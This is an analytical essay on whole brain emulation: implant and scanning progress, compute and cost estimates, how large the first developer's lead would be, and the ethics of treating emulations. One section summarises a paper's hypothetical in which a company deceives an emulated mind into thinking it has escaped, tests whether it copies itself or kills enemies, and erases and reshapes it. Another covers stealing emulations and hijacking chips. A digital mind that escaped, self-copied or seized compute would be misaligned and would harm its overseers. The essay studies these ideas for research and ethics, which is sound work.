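Existing implants do a little of the sensing. The Utah array, which surgeons have used for many years, has 96 channels. Neuropixels probes can follow up to about 100 human neurons at once, but only for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that three paralysed people had used it for a total of more than 4,900 hours, partly to control a cursor. In one of the three, some threads pulled out of place after surgery.

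An N1 has 1,024 electrodes, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or about 84 million for each electrode. Since 2008, the number of neurons researchers can record at once with electrodes has grown from a few hundred to several thousand. If the number rose tenfold every 17 years, it would take about 135 years to get from 1,024 to 86 billion. A new kind of device could make progress faster, but longer versions of today's threads probably couldn't, because they would damage too much tissue when inserted. An electrode that records a neuron also can't perform that neuron's function.

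Memory prostheses come closer to imitation. Researchers have tested them in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. Software learns how activity in one part of the hippocampus predicts activity in another, then stimulates the second part with a pattern meant to help the patient remember. The patient's own neurons still store the memory, and the prosthesis keeps no copy of it.

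Other researchers replace tissue with living cells. Surgeons have transplanted dopamine-producing cells into people with Parkinson's disease, mainly to restore the missing dopamine. In September, *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) described mice with a cortex grown from human-derived cells, which researchers made to study brain diseases. Growing a new cortex is a step towards replacement tissue, but a replacement for part of an adult's brain would also have to acquire whatever the old part had learned.

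Each of these technologies therefore does part of what is needed, but none preserves what the replaced brain region stored. A convincing first test would be to train an animal, replace the region that stores what it learned, and check whether it still remembers without retraining. The experimenters would also have to show that no other region had kept a copy.

### Whether gradual replacement needs everything scan-and-copy needs

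Gradual replacement requires nearly the same functional model as scan-and-copy, and it also requires the replacement devices, which is a reason to expect scan-and-copy first. However, gradual replacement can skip the difficult step of inferring each cell's behaviour from a still image, because a device beside a living neuron could measure that behaviour directly.

A device that watched a neuron for a few days would miss most of the changes that take weeks or happen only under certain conditions, such as stress or illness. Its designers would therefore have to know the general rules of learning beforehand and use the device's measurements to fit them to the particular cell. Those rules are also the hardest part of the functional model that scan-and-copy needs.

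The shortcut would help scan-and-copy as well as gradual replacement. Researchers could put the same devices into animals, record how the neurons behave, then slice the brains and image those neurons. This would give them the paired examples they need to learn how to infer behaviour from structure. Even a perfect scanner, however, would not help them get a device into a living brain.

Gradual replacement also has to meet a higher standard from the start, because a surgeon can't put the old neurons back if the devices slowly distort a patient's personality. If an emulation learns badly, engineers can correct the model and run it again from the same scan, provided the scan recorded the right molecules.

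Gradual replacement would have the advantage if a dead brain didn't contain enough information. For example, fixation might destroy a short-lived chemical state that affects how synapses change but leaves no visible trace in the structure. Researchers would then have to measure living neurons, however good their scanners were. But if devices could imitate every neuron, a person might have a nondestructive scan instead of having their neurons replaced. The main obstacle would be space, since the skull would have to hold all the neurons and all the devices at once.

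### Medical demand and biological replacement

Medical spending on replacement parts could still change the order. Patients with strokes, dementia or paralysis would benefit from a device that replaced 1% of the brain, so companies could sell each improvement and use the income to develop the next. Scan-and-copy has no comparable series of products for patients, since half a scan is no use to someone who wants to be uploaded. Medical funders do support brain mapping, however. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme to develop tools for it.

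However, a stroke patient needs a replacement part that works, and whatever the dead tissue stored is already lost. A company could therefore succeed in medicine without learning to transfer memories from healthy tissue. Medical demand is most likely to lead to safe materials, good sensors and long-lasting power supplies. Companies would have a medical market for memory transfer only if doctors began replacing tissue that was failing but still held memories, as in early dementia. That market could be very large, and it is probably the best hope for gradual replacement to catch up.

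Biological replacement doesn't require a functional model. Living neurons already follow the right rules, so a surgeon could replace small pieces of cortex with young tissue without knowing the rules. If the surgeon waited long enough between operations, the remaining brain might train each new piece. It is unknown whether old memories would survive. They might if the brain stores them across many regions and keeps renewing them, but a memory held mainly in the removed piece would disappear.

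This method could well work before any kind of upload, but it would produce a younger biological brain rather than software. Nobody could copy that brain, speed it up or restore it from a backup, so it would be no use to Hanson's firm or Salamon's safety project. The method might be good enough for people who mainly want to live longer, and it could give them time to wait for a form of uploading they trusted.

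### Preserving a brain and deciding later

People who can't wait that long could have their brains preserved, but this only partly postpones the choice of route. Gradual replacement would require doctors to revive the brain first, and nobody knows how to do that after chemical fixation. Fixation bonds the brain's proteins together, which preserves its structure for scanning, so choosing it comes close to choosing scan-and-copy. Cryonics organisations usually cool the brain with antifreeze chemicals instead.

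There is good evidence that fixation preserves the brain's structure when it starts promptly. Researchers fix tissue before they map it, and the maps show that its wiring remains traceable. The largest human sample, about one cubic millimetre of cortex, was fresh because it came from an epilepsy operation. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a whole pig brain that researchers had fixed and then stored at low temperature, after electron microscopy showed that its synapses were well preserved. Conditions are less favourable when a person dies unexpectedly. Hours may pass before fixation can begin, and by then the tissue has started to break down and blocked blood vessels can keep the fixative from reaching parts of the brain.

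Preserved structure is only indirect evidence that memories survive, because nobody can yet read a person's memories from fixed tissue. LICONN is somewhat encouraging, since antibodies can still bind to many synaptic proteins after fixation. But if the functional model depends on a molecule that the procedure washed away, no later scanner could recover it. E11's barcodes also can't be used in preserved brains, because the neurons can no longer make the proteins. Tracing a whole preserved human brain would therefore depend on software such as PATHFINDER becoming good enough to do it without barcodes.

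## How large the first developer's lead would be

The first group to get scan-and-copy to work will have the only human emulations until another group catches up. What it can do in that time depends mostly on how many emulations its computers can run, and how fast. Early writers were optimistic about both. Hanson's example copies cost $500 a year to run, and Salamon's emulated researchers thought a thousand times faster than ordinary ones. Recent estimates for a first emulation are much less optimistic.

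### Which input arrives last

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems that lead up to emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored that order with a simple model. An emulation needs computing power, a scan and a functional model, so it arrives when the last of them does:

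T = max(T_computing, T_scan, T_model)

A program picks each date at random from a range that Sandberg considered plausible, and repeats this 100,000 times. For computing power, it picks how much detail an emulation needs and how much a project can spend on computers, from $1 million to $1 billion. It then finds the year when that budget buys enough computing power. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and takes about ten more years on average. Work on the functional model starts at the same time, but its completion date varies much more, because Sandberg thought this was the hardest part to estimate.

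| Last input to arrive | Share of runs | Likely consequence | Emulations that $1 million of computing can run at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | Plenty of warning from emulated animals | 0.001 to 1 |
| Scan | 8% | Many emulations copied from a few brains | Possibly very many |
| Functional model | 35% | A sudden breakthrough, perhaps after years of no visible progress | Possibly very many |

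The warning in the first row could be long. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to the number of neurons, and computers double in power every two years, an emulated mouse would come about 20 years before an emulated person.

The other two rows involve a hardware overhang. In the most common of these runs, $1 million of computing is enough for fewer than 1,000 emulations on the day the first one works. In the extreme runs it is enough for billions, because the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computers have improved for decades. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme runs.

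The percentages depend heavily on the model's data and assumptions. When Sandberg used an older set of data on computer prices, computing power arrived last in only 32% of runs and the functional model in 51%. When he assumed steady exponential growth in computing power, the median date for emulation moved from 2064 to 2115, and computing power was generally last. He warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. The consequences in the table are more useful than the percentages because they follow from the order itself.

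### Why an earlier emulation might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg think it is generally safer for emulation to happen sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. If the best computers can barely run one emulation, its owner starts with one worker and gets more only as factories build more or better computers. If the same breakthrough came 20 years later, and the computing power a developer could afford had doubled every two years, the developer could start with about a thousand emulations. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) also argues for starting research as soon as possible, so that a shortage of computing power acts as a natural barrier after the first upload.

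Developing emulation early doesn't guarantee a shortage of computing power, though. In Sandberg's model, emulation tends to arrive later in the runs where computing power comes last, but an early breakthrough in scanning or neuroscience can still produce a large overhang. Whether there is a shortage or an overhang depends on how much computing power exists compared with how much an emulation turns out to need. The practical advice is therefore to finish the scanner and the functional model before the computers are ready.

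It may already be too late for that. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of the chips that AI companies use, which would rent for about $350 million a year. That is within the largest budget in Sandberg's model. The chips exist, but the scanner and the functional model don't. If djbinder is right, the overhang has begun and every new data centre adds to it. Computing power could still arrive last if an emulation had to track the individual molecules in each cell, because that would take far more computation.

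Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Suppose laboratories have scanned 1,000 people over ten years by the time somebody completes the functional model. With enough chips, all 1,000 could be emulated soon afterwards. If the scanner came last, the first emulations might all be copies of one or two people, and one person's copies could fill most of the jobs or hold most of the power before anyone else was scanned.

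They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Sandberg's model suggests one reason for caution, since there would be the least warning if a functional model arrived last. Emulations of a thousand different people would then arrive at once, possibly with enough computers to run many copies of each. The lead would also depend on who held the scans. If 50 laboratories held 20 each, no single developer would have much of a lead, but one firm with all 1,000 would have a larger lead than if it had scanned only one person. Some of the old scans might also lack data on molecules that the model needs.

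### Security and open research

According to Eckersley and Sandberg, the danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

A lead in emulation consists largely of files and access to computers, and a good enough attacker could take both. A rival could copy the leader's emulations and skip years of research. The leader could break into other people's machines and run its own emulations on them. By djbinder's figures, 1% of the world's AI chips could run about 20 emulations at the end of 2026, and all the chips could run about 2,000, so a developer that started with 1% and seized the rest would multiply its workforce a hundredfold. Each side would have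 a reason to attack first. If defenders have the advantage, the leader can keep its files, but it can grow only as fast as it can buy or rent chips, and others can see roughly how many it has.

The case for publishing the research also depends on how secure computers are. If the computers that run emulations are secure, Eckersley and Sandberg think open technology would be safer, because more groups could start at about the same time, which would shorten any one developer's lead. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since a thief who had stolen computing time could download everything else needed to run emulations. They think some arguments favour the more secure case, and tentatively recommend open science and free software. Their recommendation doesn't address Benson-Tilsen's objection to emulation research, because AI developers could read the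 publications however secure the computers were.

Large emulations would favour the defenders. An emulation that needs 20,000 closely linked chips can run only in a big data centre, because thousands of hijacked computers scattered around the world couldn't exchange signals quickly enough. The data centre's owner would probably notice that so much of the hardware was busy.

### What it takes to run one emulation

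Djbinder measures hardware in Nvidia H100s, chips widely used for AI. The estimate starts from a fairly detailed model, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and the software updates the whole brain 10,000 times a second. A straightforward implementation would take 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. Processing alone would take about 200,000 chips. Because the software would also have to fetch every synapse from memory at each update, the total would be between 400,000 and a million.

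Most of that work is unnecessary because a neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so nearly all the updates have no new signal to process. Software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, and stores most numbers less precisely, needs the processing power of only about 5,000 chips.

The memory requirement hardly falls, because the computer has to store a synapse even when it is silent. In the central estimate, the state of all the synapses takes up about two petabytes, and one chip holds 80 gigabytes:

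2 × 10^15 / (8 × 10^10) = 25,000 chips

Djbinder uses a rounder figure of 20,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or $20,000 to $80,000 across the range. For the central figure, Djbinder assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. Without deletions, the emulation would need about 40,000 chips. These estimates come from the memo's rougher appendices, but Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory and the links between chips limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

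The links between chips are what limit speed. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every chip has to finish a step and exchange signals with the others before any of them can start the next. At s times human speed, the time available for each step is

100 / s microseconds

With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine microseconds for communication. At ten times human speed, a step lasts only ten microseconds, so the chips can't finish the calculation in time. More chips would finish sooner, at a higher cost, but at 100 times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Salamon's thousandfold speed would shorten the step to a tenth of a microsecond, in which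 light travels 30 metres.

The chips might not have to communicate so often. Sandberg and Bostrom's limit of 300 kilometres between machines implies that a signal can take a millisecond, or ten steps, to arrive. If chips could exchange signals only once every millisecond, communication would be less of an obstacle, but the 11 microseconds of calculation for each step would still limit 20,000 chips to about nine times human speed.

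A developer would have little reason to run its emulations slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but about as much memory. If most of the cost is memory, slowing an emulation down saves little money.

Djbinder uses a published forecast that the world's supply of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One per cent of that, or 400,000 H100s, would be enough to run 20 emulations. The same share would run 50 at the end of 2027.

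### Twenty emulations with a four-year lead

Suppose a developer has emulation four years before anyone else, and runs 20 emulations at five times human speed throughout. Together they live through

4 × 20 × 5 = 400 person-years

Each emulation gets 20 years, compared with the 4,000 in Salamon's example. Twenty of her emulations would have had 80,000 between them.

Four hundred person-years is what 100 people live through in four years. If the emulations never slept, or if their owner kept restarting them from a rested state as Shulman suggested, they could work all 8,760 hours of each year instead of the 2,000 or so that an employee works. That would raise the total to about 1,750 working years, or a staff of roughly 440. The chips would cost

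20 × $40,000 × 35,040 hours ≈ $28 billion

and at $200 an hour the same money would employ about 17,500 senior professionals for the four years.

A lead of this size looks like a good laboratory's advantage over its competitors. It would not put the developer centuries ahead of them.

The developer might have more than 1% of the world's chips. With 10% it would get 4,000 person-years, and with all of them 40,000. Djbinder thinks even 1% is generous, because a chip running an emulation can't also run AI.

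### If emulations were a thousand times cheaper

The total depends mostly on the number of chips per emulation, which is also the least certain figure. The table varies only that number and assumes 400,000 chips, five times human speed and a four-year lead throughout.

| Chips per emulation | Number of emulations | Cost of an hour of work at human speed | Person-years in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
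| 40,000 | 10 | $16,000 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 20 | $8,000 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 40 | $4,000 | 800 |
| 500 | 800 | $200 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | $8 | 400,000 |

An emulation that needs 500 chips costs the same as the professional it would replace. If it needs fewer, it earns more than it costs, and the developer can use the profits to rent chips for more emulations. Hanson argues in *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) that an emulation economy would grow faster than the present one because labour could grow along with capital. The first developer would get that growth before anyone else, provided chip factories could keep up. If an emulation costs $8,000 an hour, each extra one loses money and the developer has no such advantage.

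In the bottom row, the developer again has a large lead, but of a different kind from Salamon's. The developer has the labour of a big company, while each emulation still gets only 20 years. Work that one mind has to do in sequence would go no faster than before, unless smaller emulations could also run faster because fewer chips had to wait for one another.

Time alone could bring the cost down this far. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, computing would be about a thousand times cheaper after 20 years, so a developer that first succeeded in the late 2040s might start near the bottom of the table. Djbinder's small numbers apply to an emulation that arrives soon, perhaps because AGI arrives soon and helps to build it.

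The other possibility is a simplified emulation. Djbinder cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second might be enough for the brain's cognitive work, roughly a thousandth of what the detailed model needs. But that estimate covers only processing, and memory is the tighter limit on the chips. Twenty chips hold 1.6 terabytes, or about one bit for every 13 synapses. To fit an emulation of a person into that space, engineers would have to find that most of the wiring is redundant, or discard much of what is particular to that person.

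They might do it by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation. This might be quick and fairly cheap if the smaller network can learn from activity inside each brain region, but it would get far less information from each hour of running the emulation if it could learn only from what the emulation says and does. Djbinder guesses that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident about how her beliefs and memories would change over months. Training for that might require the full emulation to live through years of experience. At five times human speed, each of those years would take 73 days and cost about $70 million. Djbinder also considers it a serious moral problem to put a person through years of life to produce training data.

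In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a simplified emulation would be closer to a simulation of the person than an emulation. That difference would matter more to a safety project than to a firm that wanted a good accountant. The simplified version would also be easier to steal because it would be smaller. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a two-petabyte emulation would take about six months to copy, while a simplified one of 1.6 terabytes would take less than four hours.

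### When purpose-built AI does the same work

The person-years above are worth less if AI can do the work more cheaply. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, emulations will probably come in the distant future or after AGI, if at all.

Djbinder calculates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips each. A competitor with 400,000 chips and no emulations could then run between 4,000 and 50,000 AI workers. The leader's 20 emulations, which need the same number of chips, do the work of 100 people. Even with only 4,000 AI workers, the competitor would match that output if each did one-fortieth as much work as a person.

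The simplified emulations do better. At 20 chips each, 400,000 chips run 20,000 of them, about the same as the number of AI workers. Djbinder still expects AI to be cheaper, because evolution shaped the brain under constraints that don't apply to computers, and a faithful copy would inherit the resulting inefficiencies. If so, the first developer might have customers who wanted to live as uploads, but it would not have a workforce that could dominate the economy.

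An AI company with a large lead could probably buy or build emulation when it wanted to. An emulation developer would find it harder to use its lead to overtake the AI company, because emulated workers would cost more than AI ones and the two companies would be competing for the same chips.

### How long rivals would need

Salamon put the lead in the nuclear arms race at four years, but a lead in emulation could be much shorter. The first developer has to create the functional model, but djbinder thinks most of that work needs to be done only once for the whole field, because people differ mainly in their wiring and much less in the rules their neurons follow. A rival that obtained the model, legally or otherwise, would still have to scan someone and find the chips to run the emulation.

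With very capable AI and enough machines, the scan would take two to four months, during which the leader's 20 emulations would live through 17 to 33 person-years. If the leader kept its model secret, a rival with the same AI would have to repeat the whole programme. That would take 7 to 20 months by djbinder's ranges, giving the leader 58 to 167 person-years. Without such AI the delay could be many years, though the rival would know that emulation was possible and would find it easier to raise money.

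Getting enough microscopes could delay a rival for longer than the science would. A one-year scan needs about 16,000 microscopes of a type that nobody yet makes in large numbers, and a three-month scan needs four times as many. Factories now produce a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Djbinder thinks 500 workers could assemble 16,000 within a year if suppliers could provide the cameras, lasers and other parts. A leader that bought up the supply, or whose government restricted exports, could add a year or more to its lead without further research.

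None of this would slow a rival that already had scans. Eckersley and Sandberg would cautiously prefer that laboratories scan people for years before anyone completes the functional model. In that case, if the model leaked or its developer published it, the developer's lead would last only until a rival rented 20,000 chips.

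## How to weigh the routes when much is already decided

When laboratories first run human emulations, most people will probably have no way to upload. By the time they can choose a route, others may already have made several of the most important decisions for them.

| What may have happened by then | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | Likely | Only slow AI progress or a long halt would put human emulation first |
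| Somebody has uploaded a person by scan-and-copy | Likely | Most of the steps already work on small pieces of tissue |
| Copies of a few people do much of the world's work | Unlikely if AGI came first | AI would probably do the same work for less |
| The first uploads are people chosen for their character | Uncertain | A firm, an army, a safety project and a hospital would each choose differently |
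| The uploads control their own files | Uncertain | Whoever pays for a scan will probably hold the files unless the law forbids it |
| Emulations have legal rights | Uncertain | No legislature has yet had an emulated person to legislate for |

In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg warned that the law might treat emulations as non-persons. He also asked who would own a scan, what to do about illegal copying, and whether an emulation has a right to run in real time.

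Some of these decisions are easier to reverse than others. A legislature can give rights to emulations that already exist, and a court can order a firm to hand over files. But nobody can restore a brain after a destructive scan, or be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen emulation.

### The transition and the person

People who argue about upload routes often mix two questions. The transition question is which route would make the arrival of uploads and advanced AI go better for the world. The personal question is which route a person should want for themselves.

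An upload route can arrive far too late to affect the transition and still matter to more people than were alive during it. Suppose scan-and-copy works in 2050 and gradual replacement in 2100. By 2100 the first developer has long since used its lead, and gradual replacement can't change that. But if people survive gradual replacement and die in scan-and-copy, the arrival of gradual replacement still determines whether people who upload afterward live or die.

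The opposite conflict is also possible. A trusted researcher might favour scan-and-copy for the world's sake because she believes copies of her would make AI safer, but reject it for her own sake because she believes it would kill her.

### A rule for the value of advocacy

Someone deciding whether to campaign for a route can estimate the value of doing so as

value = O × C × D

Here O is the chance that the choice is still open when the campaign could affect it, C is the chance that the campaign changes the choice if it is open, and D is the difference the change makes. When Hanson told Bradbury in 2000 to work out what would happen regardless of their efforts, he was in effect asking him to estimate O and C before D. D can be negative, because a campaign that drove scan-and-copy out of countries with good laws might move it to countries without them.

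The inputs depend heavily on the order in which AI and emulation arrive.

If AI comes first and there is no halt, the choice of route may stay open for a long time, because nobody would need a workforce of copied people. For the transition, D is close to zero, since the most powerful systems would already be AI. For the person, D could be as large as a whole life. C is the weak input, because AI would redo most of the research, and whoever controlled the AI would influence the choice of route far more than a campaign from decades earlier.

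In djbinder's scenario, AI comes first, but a halt between AGI and superintelligence leaves time to make emulations. If the halt lasts a year or two, only scan-and-copy could be ready in time, because doctors would have to watch patients for years before trusting a gradual procedure. O therefore depends on how long the halt lasts. C could be fairly high, since a few governments would make the decisions, but in a short halt a campaign could affect only who is scanned and on what terms.

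D is largest if emulation comes first, because the first developer could gain both a copied workforce and influence over how AGI is built. C is the limiting input because a single country or firm that refuses to cooperate can go ahead alone. If 20 countries could host a project, and campaigners had an independent 90% chance of persuading each one to ban it, they would have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of persuading them all.

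The table puts invented numbers on these judgements. D runs from 0 to 100 on a separate scale for each question, so the two right-hand columns can't be compared with each other.

| Case | Assumed chance | Transition: O × C × D | Person: O × C × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, no halt | 85% | 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9 |
| AI first, with a halt | 10% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.8 |
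| Emulation first | 5% | 0.3 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 |

In the last two cases, O is higher in the personal column because that column covers people who upload after the first developer has made its choice.

If we multiply each result by the chance of its case, the two unlikely cases supply about 89% of the value of transition advocacy, while the most likely case supplies about 88% of the value of personal advocacy. Doubling the chance of a halt to 20%, and lowering the chance of AI without a halt to match, would raise the value of transition advocacy by about 43% and change the value of personal advocacy by only 1%.

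An advocate who cares about the transition must therefore judge whether governments would halt AI. One who cares about later uploaders can largely ignore that question, but needs some reason to think that present efforts will still have an effect after AI has transformed the research. She must also judge whether people would survive each route, since D is much smaller if they survive both or neither.

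### What earlier research could add during a halt

Djbinder's memo on emulation and the AI transition examines the halt in more detail. It estimates how much investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

If AGI is ten years away, djbinder expects all emulation research done before AGI to save two months. A $100 million investment would be 15% of the spending on that research, so its share of the time saved is 0.3 months. Its share is also about 0.3 months if AGI is three or five years away, but only 0.1 months if AGI is twenty years away, because $100 million would then be a much smaller part of the total spending.

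Saving nine days matters only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. Let T be the number of months needed to make them, Δ the months saved, and h the chance per month that the halt collapses. The halt survives for T months with probability e^(−hT), so the chance that it ends during the short period that matters is approximately

hΔ × e^(−hT)

If h is tiny, the halt will last anyway. If h is large, it will collapse long before anyone has an emulation. The best case lies in between, at h = 1/T, where the expected length of the halt equals the time needed. The chance is then

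Δ/(eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Djbinder lowers this to 0.3%, because the halt is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable length. The remaining inputs are the 1% chance, described earlier, that emulations are useful and world politics permits a halt, and a guess that getting emulations in time would then cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Together they give

0.3% × 1% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

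for $100 million, or 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars.

The result changes as follows with other inputs. Except in the rows for a different investment, the spending is still $100 million.

| Change to the estimate | Percentage points of risk removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003 |
| Making the emulations takes three years | 0.001 |
| The halt has the most favourable length | 0.009 |
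| The research saves three months | 0.03 |
| The chance of the relevant world is 10% | 0.03 |
| The research saves three months and the chance is 10% | 0.3 |
| All three favourable changes | 0.9 |
| The investment is only $10 million | 0.015 |
| The investment is $1 billion | 0.0005 |

The expected length of the halt affects the answer much less than the time saved and the chance of the relevant world, both of which are guesses. The chance is at least 0.3% for any expected length between about four months and seven years, so djbinder's figure is cautious by a factor of three at most. Someone who shares Salamon's confidence in emulated researchers might give a 50% chance that emulations would be useful, which alone would multiply the answer by five. The time saved would also be larger if the AI available during the halt fell well short of superintelligence.

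The last two rows reflect diminishing returns. Djbinder thinks $10 million would save 0.15 months and $1 billion would save 0.5, only 0.2 months more than $100 million would. Djbinder suggests that spending $10 million might be worthwhile but spending $1 billion is clearly not.

The same formula can compare routes. If gradual replacement needed, for example, 20 years of work after AGI, the probability that saving 0.3 months would help is at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 240), or about 0.05%. It would be that high only if the halt's expected length were 20 years. Money meant to help during a fragile halt should therefore go to scan-and-copy, if it goes to emulation at all.

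Djbinder deliberately leaves out the longer term, the moral status of emulations, and any risks they might create after the transition. The estimate also doesn't subtract any harm caused by faster AI progress. So a low score is a reason not to fund emulation for the sake of the transition, but it has no bearing on whether people living a century later will have a way to upload that they would survive.

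### Emma and the costs of trial and error

Neither the advocacy rule nor djbinder's estimate accounts for harm to the emulations made during development. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) examines this harm through an imaginary emulation called Emma.

In their story, AI disasters in the late 2030s lead governments to ban any system more advanced than the best of 2030. By 2080 a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and monkeys, and attempts a human, Emma. The company combines scans of thousands of volunteers rather than copying one person, and sets many of Emma's parameters to the volunteers' averages, so at first she has almost no coherent thoughts. Engineers then adjust her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity she is like someone dreaming or psychotic, and after about a million more she can think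 clearly.

Safety testing then begins. The company tricks Emma into believing she has escaped, and gives her what look like chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her again. It repeatedly induces stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. This stage takes ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. Tests on groups of copies add about ten billion subjective years.

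Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that the company does to Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys earlier versions of her and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits and confines her. It also stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They add that a mind developed so strangely might suffer in ways that humans can't imagine, so a developer would have to show that it had avoided other wrongs as well.

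They do not claim that Emma's treatment is typical, and early emulations would be too expensive to mistreat on that scale. At five times human speed, one emulation lives through ten years in two calendar years, so fitting ten million years into that time would require a million emulations running at once. At 20,000 chips each, they would need 20 billion chips, about 500 times the supply forecast for the end of 2026. If each needed only 20 chips, half the forecast supply would be enough. Mistreatment could therefore grow as hardware improved, after the public had stopped paying attention to the first few cases.

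### How much of Emma's case applies to uploads

A faithful upload would begin with a person's memories and values, so her developers wouldn't need millions of years to make her coherent. She could also consent before the scan, which Emma can't do because she doesn't exist until the company has begun to shape her, and because the tests work only if she doesn't know about them.

Bradley and Saad point out that someone who agrees to emulation at one stage may not agree at another if her psychology changes in between. For example, a volunteer might agree to 1,000 copies before the scan, and one of the copies might object. They also think we should demand stronger evidence of informed consent when a procedure mainly benefits other people, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. By that standard, a volunteer for a safety project should face closer questioning than a dying patient who wants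 to live as an upload.

The methods that make emulations useful to a safety project resemble some of the worst things OpenMind does. Salamon suggested testing an emulation repeatedly from the same starting state, and Shulman suggested selecting the best copies and deleting the rest. Testers might have to make an emulation believe she has real power to find out how she would behave with it. A person who uploads for her own sake and controls her own files doesn't need these methods, though she benefits from a functional model that developers probably tested on less fortunate emulations.

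Keeping backups only partly solves the problem. Bradley and Saad observe that saving Emma's earlier versions reduces the number of minds the company destroys but increases the number it creates, and somebody could still delete the backups later. They also reject the idea that the company could make up for suffering by giving Emma plenty of pleasure. Kindness to a colleague doesn't excuse punching her, and a good life for a later copy can't compensate an earlier one.

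A developer might reply that less ethical rivals would win if it stopped to treat emulations well. Bradley and Saad answer that because every competitor can use this excuse, it helps create the race that is supposed to justify it. They think the leading developer has a special duty not to start such a race, though they admit that the ethics of technological races are difficult. Their answer is strongest against a developer whose lead is long enough to outlast the delay, and weaker against one whose rivals are only weeks behind and will not slow down whatever it does.

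The problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has interests that matter morally at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put it below 1%. Even at 1%, ten billion subjective years of testing would amount to an expected 100 million years of experience.

### Sandberg's principle of analogy

The ethical problems begin well before anyone emulates a person. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. According to BioEdge, this means people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would then be just as wrong on an emulated mouse.

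Emulated animals might eventually replace laboratory animals, but Sandberg noted, according to Gizmodo, that developing an accurate emulation would probably require experiments on living animals first. He also cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argued in 2003 that creating software that can suffer would be deeply unethical.

MercatorNet quotes the view that, under the same approach, if doctors may not "pull the plug" on a biological patient, nobody may do it to a human emulation in the same condition. A virus or a modelling error could therefore leave many emulated patients whom nobody is allowed to delete.

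The burden would depend on whether their keepers could pause them. By djbinder's figures, running one emulation costs about $350 million a year. Storing two petabytes at the cloud price djbinder uses, $20 per terabyte a month, costs

2,000 × $20 × 12 = $480,000 a year

A developer could therefore store more than 700 paused emulations for the price of running one. Somebody might later repair an emulation that was paused rather than deleted. But if emulations had a right to run in real time, their keepers couldn't pause them against their will, and even a rich country could support only a limited number at these prices.

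The principle is easiest to apply when the emulation has a definite original. Emma initially has thousands of originals and behaves like none of them. On a cautious reading, she would count as a human patient with a severe disorder, which would prohibit most of the trial and error that produced her. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes a duty of care towards flawed early emulations. He also compares an early scan to assisted suicide with unknown odds of success.

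### Whether gradual replacement moves the costs to patients

Gradual replacement avoids some of these problems because there is no separate emulation to own, delete or restart during the procedure. The patient is a legal person from the beginning, so she can complain, sue and refuse the next operation. If a device harms her, it harms only one person, and nobody can repeat the harm on a thousand copies overnight.

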